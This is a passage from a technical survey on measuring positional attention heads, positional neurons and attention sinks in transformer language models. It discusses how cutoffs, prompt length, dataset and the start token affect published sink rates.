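It is also possible to score a head without running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, computes how much the rotation could change a head's scores:

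$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D}\frac{\|G(\Delta)-G(0)\|^2}{\|G(0)\|^2}$$

Here $G(\Delta)$ is the matrix that produces the score for two tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart, $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $D$ contains the powers of two from 1 up to the context length. If ρ is zero, distance has no direct effect on the head's scores at any distance in $D$. A large ρ shows only that the head can use position, because with the vectors it receives in practice, its scores may still depend little on distance.

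Bento tested ρ on induction heads, which match content and should therefore have low values. In four rotary models, the correlation between ρ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads were all in the bottom 7% to 30% by ρ. There is no comparable test on previous-token heads, so the evidence supports using ρ to rule out positional heads more than it supports using ρ to find them.

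Even a head with ρ = 0 has weights that vary with position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that the causal mask makes the softmax denominator depend on how far into the text a token is. If all scores are equal, for example, the tenth token gives each visible token a weight of 0.1 and the hundredth gives each 0.01.

The largest-weight criterion has also been used in rotary models, but to identify retrieval heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides a fact in a long text and counts a head as a retrieval head if its largest weight falls on the fact often enough, with a default cutoff of 0.1. The count depends on the cutoff and the length of the text, and for OLMo it ranged from 81 to 95 heads across sets of lengths. In the same model, this score had a correlation of only 0.54 with a stricter score, which measures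 attention from the answer's tokens back to the fact. Masking the selected heads made recall collapse, while masking random heads did not, so the group matters for recall even though its exact membership is uncertain.

### Scoring neurons by mutual information

A feed-forward neuron produces one number for each token. In OPT models this number is either zero or positive, so the neuron is plainly off or on. In their study of these models, Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens. For each neuron, let $f_p$ be the share of texts in which it is on at position $p$, and $f$ the share of all tokens for which it is on. The score is the mutual information between the neuron's state and the position:

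$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

The score is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position. It reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if the neuron is always on at half the positions and always off at the rest. Voita and colleagues call a neuron positional if its score exceeds 0.05.

This cutoff favours neurons that are on about half the time, as three invented neurons show.

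| Neuron's activity in 2,048 tokens | Mutual information | Share of its on/off uncertainty explained by position | Positional at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on at the first 17 positions, off elsewhere | 0.048 | 100% | no |
| Always on at the first 18 positions, off elsewhere | 0.0504 | 100% | yes |
| On 34% of the time in the first half, 66% in the second | 0.052 | 7.5% | yes |

Position completely determines the state of the neuron in the top row, but the neuron fails because it is so rarely on. The neuron in the bottom row passes even though position explains very little of its behaviour. The top-row failure is a problem because Voita and colleagues began their search after noticing neurons that were active only at the first few positions. (With base-2 logarithms, the boundary would be at 12 positions instead of 18.)

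The share in the third column is the mutual information divided by the entropy of the neuron's on/off state, which treats rare and common activity alike. Reporting both numbers would be sensible, since a very rarely active neuron can have a high share by chance. Chance also inflates the mutual information by roughly $1/(2M)$ for $M$ texts, which is negligible with a thousand texts but as large as the cutoff with ten.

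Voita and colleagues plot the neurons that pass in each model but do not give a total. They state a count only for the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, where ten neurons switch on and off over successive ranges of positions. The ten patterns are nearly identical apart from a shift, and together they cover every position. Such neurons are the most common positional type in models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters, while the larger models have none.

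In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to GPT-2 to look for "universal" neurons, which activate on the same inputs in models from different training runs. For each neuron, they found the most correlated neuron in each of four other runs, averaged the four correlations and subtracted a baseline from randomly rotated neurons. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons scored above 0.5. They do not claim a principled basis for this cutoff.

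Some of these universal neurons respond to absolute position, mostly in the first three layers. Gurnee and colleagues plot examples, including 20 from a GPT-2 small model, but they do not give a mutual-information cutoff or say how many such neurons they found. They also do not explain how they defined a neuron's state for this test. The definition matters because GPT-2's activation function rarely outputs exactly zero, so it is not obvious when a neuron counts as "on".

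The two studies therefore show that positional neurons exist in these models but not how common they are. It is also uncertain whether the models need them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that setting universal neurons to zero changes the model's predictions, while zeroing all other neurons has little effect. It also found that universal neurons in early layers are especially important. But that test treats universal neurons as a group, so the effect could come from neurons that respond to particular words rather than to position.

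### Separating position from content

A neuron can have high mutual information with position without responding to position itself, because different parts of a document contain different things. An encyclopedia article opens with a definition, and a computer program often opens with a licence notice and a list of imports. Suppose a neuron responds to such opening material and is on for 60% of the first 200 tokens and 5% of the other 1,848. Its mutual information with position is 0.088, above the cutoff of 0.05.

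As a safeguard, Voita and colleagues compared several types of text. If a neuron switches on over the same range of positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, a licence notice is unlikely to explain it. This is good evidence that neurons with sharp, repeating ranges are positional, because it is hard to think of any content that would recur at exactly those positions in all three. The evidence is weaker for neurons that become more or less active as the text goes on. For instance, later tokens in almost any text are more likely to repeat earlier ones, so a neuron that detects repetition would look positional in every type of text.

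Random cropping deals more directly with document openings. The experimenter starts each prompt at a random point in a long document, so the prompt's first token might be the 700th token of an article. A neuron that responds to position will keep its original pattern, whereas one that responds to introductions will be active wherever an introduction falls, and its average activity will be roughly the same at every position in the prompt. The documents need to be much longer than the prompts, since otherwise most crops would still begin near an opening.

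Shuffling the tokens within each prompt also gives every position the same mix of words. If the positional pattern survives, the original word order cannot have caused it. But shuffling destroys grammar and meaning, so if the pattern disappears, the neuron may have been responding to content, or it may track position only in normal text.

Cropping and shuffling don't remove the repetition problem, because later tokens still have more predecessors to repeat. Sequences of random tokens with no repeats would remove it, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is easily large enough to build them. Neither Voita and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues report any of these three controls, so some of their neurons with less sharp positional patterns may respond partly to content.

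The same confusion arises for heads, because grammatically related words are often neighbours. In Voita and colleagues' translation data, always choosing the most common relative position finds the adjective that modifies a noun 72% of the time. They therefore call a head syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than this positional baseline. Their best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, so it does not qualify. It is unclear from their wording whether 10% is relative or means percentage points. Their best head for finding the verb that an adverb modifies reached 52% against a baseline of 46%, which is 13% higher in relative terms but only six percentage points, so it qualifies only under the first reading.

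Li reduces the influence of grammar by running the head detectors on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head that attends to the previous token in these sequences cannot be following a grammatical relation. It might behave differently on ordinary text, so the score shows only what the head does when no meaningful content competes with position.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, developed a test that moves content around within a prompt. They call a head positional on a given prompt if its scores stay at the same positions when the earlier tokens change places, and symbolic if each score follows its token. They also prove that a head can be both only if its attention is uniform. If $\lambda$ stands for the head's scores, then

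$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le \overline{\delta_{\text{pos}}^2} + \overline{\delta_{\text{sym}}^2}$$

where $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the change in the score at a fixed position when the tokens move, $\delta_{\text{sym}}$ is the change in a token's score when that token moves, and the bars are averages over all rearrangements. If both changes are small, the scores must be nearly equal.

To apply this to real models, Urrutia and colleagues divide the prompt into blocks, swap two at a time, and use cosine similarity to compare the average attention on the two locations before and after each swap. If a head gives one location three times as much attention as the other and this does not change, the similarity is 1. If the attention moves with the text, the similarity is still 0.6, because the cosine similarity between two lists of positive numbers is always above zero. With a ratio of ten to one,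 it would be 0.2. An intermediate positional score can therefore come from a purely symbolic head whose attention is only mildly uneven, so the score should be read alongside the symbolic score.

They tested rotary models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. Symbolic heads mostly used low rotary frequencies, and positional heads used moderately high ones. Heads that used the very highest frequencies scored high on both measures, meaning their attention was close to uniform. This seems to conflict with *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, which found sharply focused heads at the highest frequencies in Gemma 7B. Different methods may explain the conflict, since averaging over a block can hide attention to a single token.

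The definition also depends on what counts as content. In GPT-2, the vector that a head receives already includes the token's position, and the attention formula makes no further use of position. Rearranging these vectors moves the scores with them, so every GPT-2 head is symbolic by the formal definition, including its previous-token heads. A previous-token head is positional if the experimenter rearranges the words instead, because the position vectors then stay in place. Rearranging the words is better for comparing models, because the result does not depend on where a model adds positional information.

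Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, used these scores to follow a rotary model during training. The model had 12 layers with one head each, and learned either to count back a given number of places or to follow a chain of matching letters. Both scores started high because an untrained model's attention is nearly uniform. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The counting task produced both types, while the letter task produced only symbolic heads. They call a head "pure" once one score is high enough and the other low enough, but give no thresholds, so the point at which heads became pure is approximate.

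Tests of positional heads in rotary models are fairly well developed, but very little comparable work exists on neurons. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the mutual-information test on a rotary model. Gurnee and colleagues included Pythia-160M, which uses partial rotary encoding, in their count of universal neurons, but the position neurons they plot are from GPT-2.

Rotary models could well have positional neurons. When Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with no position encoding, it still developed neurons with strong positional patterns, though none that switched on and off repeatedly. Repeating the test on a recent rotary model would first require deciding when a neuron counts as on, because many of these models use SwiGLU, whose output can be positive or negative.

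## Changing the prompt: length, content and the start token

A head's sink score is an average over one prompt, so changing the prompt can change whether the same model is judged to have a sink. Part of this effect is arithmetic and applies to every model. The rest depends on what the sink is tied to, such as the first position or the start token. These two are hard to tell apart on ordinary prompts because the start token usually occupies the first position.

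### What length does to the score

Take a head with no preferences, in which the token at position $i$ gives each of the $i$ tokens it can see a weight of $1/i$. In a prompt of $T$ tokens the first position then scores

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1T\right)$$

The uniform baseline is 0.31 at 9 tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly passes a cutoff of 0.3 on a prompt that short. At 64 tokens the baseline is 0.07.

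The first token's weight on itself is always 1, which also inflates the score on short prompts. If every later token gives the first one a weight of 0.25, the score is $0.25 + 0.75/T$. That is 0.325 at 10 tokens and 0.262 at 64, and the head fails the 0.3 cutoff from 15 tokens on, even though the weight from each later token is still 0.25.

Both effects fade after a few dozen tokens, but dilution does not. Suppose the first token's score before softmax is always 5 higher than that of any other token, and the others are all equal. The first token then gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of each rival. But the number of rivals grows with the prompt, and the token at position $i$ gives the first one

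$$A_{i,1} = \frac{148}{148 + (i-1)}$$

The table shows the resulting sink scores. The last row shows the ratio of the first token's weight to each rival's that is needed for a score of 0.3, when all rivals have equal weight.

| | 16 tokens | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Every later token gives 0.25 | 0.297 | 0.262 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
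| First token gets 148 times each rival's weight | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Factor needed to score 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 37 | 148 | 595 |

The head in the third row has the same preference at every length, but it passes the 0.3 cutoff easily at 64 tokens, just misses it at 1,024 and looks unremarkable at 4,096. On long prompts, the factor required to pass is about a seventh of the number of tokens, so a fixed cutoff is a stricter test of preference on a longer prompt.

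Cutoffs that are multiples of an even share err in the opposite direction, because no token can receive more than 100 times an even share when there are 100 or fewer tokens. In the example with a factor of 148, a query passes the 100-times rule only from position 305 onward. At 64 tokens, this head therefore cannot have a sink by the 100-times rule, even though it has a very strong one by the other rule.

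Yang and Song's rule, which averages only over tokens from position 16 onward, deals with the first two effects but not with dilution. Evenly spread attention then scores about 0.03 at 64 tokens, and the head that gives a constant 0.25 scores 0.25 at any length. An alternative is the logarithm of the ratio between the first token's weight and the average weight of the others, which is 5 at every length in the example. But in practice the other tokens don't get equal weight. If two relevant words take most of the remaining attention, averaging them with hundreds of irrelevant tokens makes the first token's lead over those two words look much larger than it is.

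*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* acknowledges the problem and calls for length-aware metrics but doesn't propose one. For now, it is probably safest to compare models at one fixed length, as Gu and colleagues do, and to report the uniform baseline next to the result.

### Cutoff, dataset and length together

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (September 2026) has the most detailed published tables on how these choices interact. It tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The rates below are for the first position in 64-token Wikipedia passages without a start token.

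| Model | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.3% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.3% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 86.8% | 81.7% | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 74.3% | 73.4% | 68.9% | 56.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.6% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The models rank in the same order at every cutoff ε, which is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on ε at this length. The conclusion about a single model may still depend on it. More than a fifth of Mistral's heads pass at 0.2 and almost none at 0.4, while the choice of ε makes little difference for Llama-2-7B.

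The paper reports sink rates across datasets and lengths only for an artificial sink. The experimenters made the token at position 16 a second sink by forcing it to attend only to itself in every layer. They then measured its sink rate on Wikipedia passages, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SlimPajama (a mixed training corpus). These are the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Text | Tokens | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
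|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32 | 93.2% | 89.3% | 68.7% | 14.9% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 92.5% | 84.0% | 53.1% | 1.0% |
| Wikipedia | 128 | 91.8% | 78.7% | 42.6% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 256 | 91.3% | 75.4% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| GSM8K | 128 | 87.9% | 51.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| SlimPajama | 128 | 89.1% | 46.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

At a cutoff of 0.2, neither length nor subject appears to matter much. At 0.4, going from 32 to 256 tokens cuts the rate almost in half, and changing the text at 128 tokens lowers it from 42.6% to 1.8%. The attention is the same under both cutoffs, but many heads score between 0.2 and 0.4, so a modest shift in scores moves them across one cutoff and not the other.

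The scores bunch there because the new sink shares attention with the old one. Two positions cannot both receive more than half of the attention from the same queries, so a cutoff of 0.5 is almost bound to reject one of a pair. The difference between datasets is harder to explain, but punctuation may contribute. LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first period or line break, and a third sink there would leave less attention for the other two.

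The choice of text can change which model has the higher sink rate. With 64 tokens and a cutoff of 0.3, the forced sink's rate on Wikipedia is 84.0% in Llama-2-7B and 74.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, but on GSM8K it is 55.6% in Llama-2-7B and 67.7% in Llama-3.2-3B. A natural sink that takes nearly all of a head's attention should be much less sensitive to the choice of text, because its scores are further from the cutoff.

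Gu and colleagues tested natural sinks on 100 samples from each of the 17 domains of the Pile, a training corpus that includes computer code, patents, court opinions and email. At cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.3, the first position's sink rate was similar across domains in all four models they tested. At 0.4 it fluctuated slightly. This is fairly strong evidence that the subject of ordinary text makes little difference to the sink rate, at least in models whose heads mostly score well above 0.3.

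### Random and repeated tokens

Gu and colleagues also tried two types of prompt that are not language: tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a single random token repeated throughout.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

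A sink that still appears on random tokens does not depend on grammar or meaning. The zeros in the last column have a cause other than the repeated token's lack of meaning, so they do not contradict this.

Mistral and the LLaMA models use rotary encoding, which changes only queries and keys, not the token's embedding. If a prompt repeats a single token, the copies therefore enter the first layer as identical vectors. Each attention head averages their value vectors, which are also identical, so its output is the same at every position whatever the weights are. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so the copies leave the layer identical too. The same argument applies to every later layer, so all the copies develop the same massive activations as the first token.

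Later tokens then see a whole row of equally good sinks and spread their attention over them. For a rotary model, Gu and colleagues prove that the token at position $t$ gives any one copy at most

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}$$

where $\xi$ limits the product of the query's and the key's lengths. This tends to zero as the prompt grows, but it may say little about a short one. At 64 tokens the limit is 0.105 if $\xi = 1$ and 0.997 if $\xi = 5$. The theorem explains why the sink must eventually disperse, and the measurements show that 64 tokens are enough in these models.

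Calling this state "no sink" is misleading. A test of attention to the first position finds no sink, but a test of that position's activations finds the usual extreme values, as *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* confirmed in Llama-3.2-3B. Every position has the property that normally distinguishes the first, so none stands out.

Partial repetition can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a 64-token prompt opens with several copies of one token, and the later tokens give the copies 0.9 of their attention in total. If the copies share it equally, the first position scores 0.90 with one copy, 0.46 with two, 0.31 with three and 0.24 with four. The head therefore falls below 0.3 with four copies, even though the later tokens still give 0.9 of their attention to sinks.

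Published measurements show this sharing. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* inserted one different token into a sequence of one repeated token. When the different token came second, after one copy of the repeated token, 65.3% of Llama-2-7B's heads passed a cutoff of 0.5. When it came third, after two copies, only 8.4% did. At a cutoff of 0.3, the rate fell much less, from 79.6% to 68.3%, as expected if two positions each took somewhat less than half of the attention.

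Very short repeated prompts produce the opposite error. On 16 copies of one token, 95.9% of Llama-2-7B's heads passed a cutoff of 0.2, and 0.01% passed 0.3. Perfectly even attention over 16 tokens already scores 0.21, so a head can pass the lower cutoff without any fluctuation. The paper instead attributes the result to normal fluctuations around a baseline that is high on short prompts.

A prompt of one token followed by copies of a different token is a good test of dilution because it nearly matches the arithmetic example, where the first position's rivals are all equal. The table gives the first position's sink rate on such prompts at a cutoff of 0.3.

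| Model | 16 tokens | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 89.3% | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.9% | 80.2% | 77.4% | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 79.2% | 65.5% | 54.8% | 46.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.8% | 28.2% | 15.5% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

All five models have a sink in most of their heads at 16 tokens, but Pythia has almost none at 64. If the other tokens really do get about equal attention, most of Pythia's heads must give the first token between 2 and 9 times as much attention as each of the others, which is a real but weak preference. Llama-2-7B barely changes because the preference is far stronger in most of its heads. Pythia's 73.4% on ordinary text of the same length shows that its sink depends on content much more than Llama's does.

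### Position, token or start token

The first token differs from the rest in several ways. It has the first position's encoding, no tokens come before it, and in many models it is a start token that began nearly every training text. Experimenters can change these properties one at a time.

In GPT2-XL, the position vectors matter most. They are learned in training and keep repeated tokens from becoming identical, which is why the sink persists on repeated tokens. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5, the first position's sink rate fell from 62.28% to 1.44%, and the fifth's rose to 57.63%. When they instead replaced the first vector with a copy of the fifth, the first position's rate fell to 0.20%, and the fifth's did not rise. The 62.28% baseline was measured on repeated tokens, which differ only in their position vectors, so the vectors may matter less on ordinary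 text.

Rotary models have no such vector to move. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, and the sink rate hardly changed in four of five models but rose from 3.4% to 15.3% in Mistral. The first token can attend only to itself, and this isolation had much more effect than its rotation. Making token 16 attend only to itself was enough to create a sink there.

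The table lists these interventions. All rates use a cutoff of 0.3. The start-token rows come from prompts with a start token, and the other rows come from prompts without one.

| Model | Intervention | Rate at first position | Rate at altered position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Swap position vectors 1 and 5 | 1.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Give the first key another position's rotation | 92.7% | – |
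| Llama-2-7B | Make token 16 attend only to itself | 91.6% | 84.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Swap the start token with token 16 | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Make token 16 attend only to itself | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Swap the start token with token 16 | 16.8% | 63.8% |

In Llama-2-7B, a token becomes a sink if it is either first in the prompt or the start token, so moving the start token out of first position produces two sinks. In Mistral, the sink mostly follows the start token. Both models have a sink rate above 90% when the start token is first, so a researcher who tested only that arrangement would miss the difference.

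Attending only to itself matters because attention normally mixes. A later token's attention output is an average of many value vectors, whereas the first token's output comes from its own value vector alone. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put this into a simple model. They assume that all value vectors have length 1, and that each has the same cosine $\alpha$ with a shared direction. If a token's attention weights are $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

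$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. For a token that attends evenly to $n$ others the sum is $1/n$, and the length shrinks towards $\alpha$ as the parts that differ cancel out. Measurements in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B fit this, with an average length of 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token 64 places later. But the second token's average length is 0.82, only 6% shorter than the first's. That difference seems a poor basis for telling the two apart, so the later blocks probably rely more on direction. Peng and colleagues also found that the direction is unusually consistent at the first position. Feed-forward blocks then amplify the signal into a very long vector.

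Unmixed output also explains the repeated-token result, since averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* found clear support for this explanation in Qwen2-7B and both Llama models, but weaker and less consistent effects in Mistral and Pythia.

If position alone is sufficient, nearly any token should develop a massive activation when it comes first. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested almost the whole vocabulary and found this pattern. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens (99.65%) developed massive activations in first position. The share was lowest in the two Qwen2.5 models, at 98.40%, and highest in the two Qwen3 models, at 99.93%. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values. Because these characters are rare, the share of real prompts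 with a massive activation at the start should be even higher.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain that when a token can attend only to itself, as is the case for the first token, attention reduces to one fixed matrix, which pushes almost any embedding towards the direction that triggers the extreme values. Periods and line breaks can also reach that direction at later positions. Their normalised vectors are unusually large in the early layers, so in many heads they attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token does.

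The probe is strong evidence about position, but it measured activations rather than attention and covered only Llama and Qwen. Other families behave differently.

### Adding and removing the start token

Researchers do not always say whether their prompts include the start token (BOS). According to Owen and colleagues, Mingjie Sun and colleagues left it out by default in the work that introduced massive activations, although most models are meant to be used with it. Owen and colleagues therefore tested each model with and without it.

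In Google's Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, massive activations appeared only with the start token. The Gemma-3 models had them in both cases, but they were much smaller without it. The published comparison of activation sizes uses a single short sentence ("Summer is warm. Winter is cold"), so other sentences might produce massive activations without the start token. Even so, almost any word in first position produces massive activations in Llama, and an ordinary word did not in these three Gemma models, so the vocabulary probe's result does not extend to every model.

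Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B both pass the activation criterion only with a start token, but Gemma-7B depends much more on the massive activations. When Owen and colleagues kept the start token and set these activations to zero, Gemma-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.40 to more than $10^{24}$, while Gemma-2-9B's rose from 6.38 to 7.09.

Omitting the start token can also change where attention goes without removing the sink. Owen and colleagues trained their billion-parameter LLaMA-style model with a start token on every document. With that token in the prompt, attention concentrated on it in all layers. Without it, attention was less concentrated and split between the first word and the period. A first-position score would therefore indicate a weaker sink, though some of the attention has only moved to the period.

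Researchers disagree about whether removing the start token weakens the sink in large models. Peng and colleagues report that Barbero and colleagues measured a lower sink rate after removing it. Peng's group objects that averaging the rate over all layers hides where the drop occurs, and recomputes it without the earliest layers. All rates below are for the first position at a cutoff of 0.3.

| Model | Start token | All layers | Without first layer | Without first two layers |
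|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 93.69% | 95.52% | 95.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 89.40% | 92.28% | 95.35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | yes | 90.32% | 92.07% | 91.53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | no | 79.49% | 84.79% | 90.85% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | yes | 87.45% | 88.27% | 87.91% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | no | 1.87% | 1.93% | 1.92% |

For Llama, the two sides agree on the facts more than the dispute suggests. Removing the start token lowers the sink rate, almost entirely in the first two layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so one can calculate the rate in each of those two from the averages. It falls from about 37% to zero in the first layer and from about 99% to zero in the second. The overall rate falls by only four percentage points because there is almost no loss in the other thirty layers. Whether this counts as a weaker sink depends on whether the claim concerns the early layers.

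In Mistral the sink at the first position disappears at every depth. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The start token often falls outside the window, so they argue that the model learned to recognise the token itself and never developed a sink based on position. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without the window.

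They also conclude that the start token is the sole cause of Mistral's sink, which may go too far. Their rate covers only the first position, while *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* lists rates for other positions. Without a start token, positions 15, 16 and 17 in Mistral have rates of 1.87%, 3.73% and 1.87% at a cutoff of 0.3. In the other four models, the rates at these positions are all below 1%.

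Each of these small rates is an average over 100 prompts, so it could come from strong sinks in only a few of them. If two prompts had a sink at position 15 in about 93% of heads, the average would be close to 1.87%, and four such prompts would give about 3.73% at position 16. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 lowers the three rates only to 1.43%, 2.85% and 1.46%. This small drop fits strong sinks in a few prompts, because weak attention spread over all the prompts would fall below the higher cutoff. The 6.60% rate at position 8 fits seven such prompts. So Mistral probably has a strong sink in at least some prompts, on an early token whose position varies between texts. Recording the highest-scoring position in each prompt would show how common this is.

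Removing the start token lowered Mistral's average prediction loss slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.66 to 2.79. The Mistral result doesn't prove that the model can function without a sink, because the sink may only have moved to another token. The texts were also at most 64 tokens long, so they may be too short to reveal a problem that appears on long inputs.

The start token may also affect Gu and colleagues' comparison of inputs. Their 97.49% for Mistral on ordinary text resembles the rates that others measured with a start token, but their zero on repeated tokens would be very unlikely with one, because the start token would differ from the repeated tokens after it. Part of Mistral's drop from ordinary to random text could therefore come from the missing start token rather than the missing grammar. This is uncertain, because they tested an earlier version of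 the model, which may behave differently.

Peng and colleagues also repeated the opening token up to eight times and left the copies out of the loss. Eight start tokens raised the loss of Llama-3.2-1B by 0.70 compared with one, which roughly doubles perplexity. Eight copies of the text's own first token raised it by only 0.34. They take this as a sign that a sink based on position is more stable than one based on the start token's embedding. The difference may instead arise because a row of start tokens is a stranger input than a repeated word, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

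Training experiments show how a particular token can become the sink. Gu and colleagues trained small models on text in which the same token always occupied position 1, 2 or 3. The sink formed on that token each time, with sink rates of 74.11%, 69.03% and 69.64% respectively. When the fixed token was in position 2 or 3, the sink rate at the first position was zero, even though the first token could still attend only to itself. A start token is the usual example of a token with a fixed position, so it makes sense that some models attach the sink to it.

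A model can develop a sink without a start token. Peng and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters, one with a start token and one without. After 20 billion tokens of text, the sink rate was 36.33% in the model with the start token and 10.34% in the other. After 100 billion, the rates were 76.58% and 79.89%, and the models performed about equally well on standard benchmarks. Barbero and colleagues found that data packing, the way documents are joined into training sequences, also influences the sink. Packing can determine whether the start token always comes first in a sequence or often appears in the middle, and so whether the model can rely on finding it in the first position.

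## The layer at which a sink appears, and whether it lasts

The sink rate pools the heads from all layers, so it can't show at which layer a sink begins or ends. If every head in a 36-layer model has a sink from the eighth layer on, and none does before, the sink rate is 29/36, or 81%. A model in which 81% of the heads in every layer have a sink has the same rate. To tell the two models apart, a researcher needs another cutoff for deciding when a single layer has a sink.

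### The onset layer and its settings

Yang and Song work with one prompt at a time and number both tokens and layers from zero. For each head, they average the weight that position 0 receives from all tokens at position $q_{\min}$ or later (the query window). They then compute $s^{(\ell)}$, the share of heads in layer $\ell$ whose average exceeds ε. The prompt's onset layer is the first layer where this share reaches a quorum θ:

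$$\tau = \min\{\ell : s^{(\ell)} \ge \theta\}$$

Their standard settings are $q_{\min} = 16$, ε = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, so a layer with 32 heads needs 16 that pass. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) appears to count a layer as soon as one head qualifies. Even under this looser rule, one of its models, with about a billion parameters, had no sink in its lowest four layers at any checkpoint.

Yang and Song tried 24 settings, combining two query windows (from position 8 or 16), four values of ε (0.2 to 0.5) and three quorums (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6). They also labelled each model by how its onset layers were distributed over the prompts. Zhipu AI's GLM models have 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen models have 7 and 8 billion.

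| Model | Prompts that reach the quorum | Median onset layer | Labels over the 24 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72–100% | 4 | fixed-depth partial 19, clustered 5 |
| Qwen3 | 100% | 7 | deterministic 14, clustered 10 |
| GLM-4 | 100% | 5–8 | deterministic 15, clustered 9 |
| GLM-Z1 | 98–100% | 6–11 | dispersed 15, deterministic 5, clustered 4 |

Raising ε can only reduce the number of heads counted, and raising θ increases the number required. For a given query window, stricter cutoffs can therefore delay a prompt's onset or eliminate it, but cannot make it earlier. GLM-4's median onset of 5 must occur at the loosest pair of cutoffs (ε = 0.2, θ = 0.4) and its median of 8 at the strictest.

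Changing the quorum moves the onset more when the sink appears gradually across layers. If the share of heads with a sink jumps from 10% in one layer to 90% in the next, all three quorums give the same onset. If the share climbs by five percentage points per layer, raising the quorum from 40% to 60% delays the onset by four layers. The fixed medians suggest that the onset is sudden for most prompts in the Qwen models.

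A fixed median is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, though. At the standard settings, 40 of 50 Qwen3 prompts had their onset at layer 7 and the other 10 at layer 3. Another 14 prompts could have moved from layer 7 to layer 3 without changing the median. Such shifts can change the labels, which vary across settings in every model. GLM-Z1 is "dispersed" in 15 settings and "deterministic" in five, with the same text and weights. Yang and Song therefore treat the labels as summaries and the full distribution of onsets as the main result.

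### Longer prompts

All 24 settings use prompts of 64 tokens. Yang and Song ran separate checks on Qwen3 at the standard settings, cutting 30 long texts to three lengths and testing two larger collections.

| Texts | Tokens | Onset before layer 7 | Onset at layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 50 prompts | 64 | 10 | 40 |
| 500 Wikipedia prompts | 64 | 44 | 456 |
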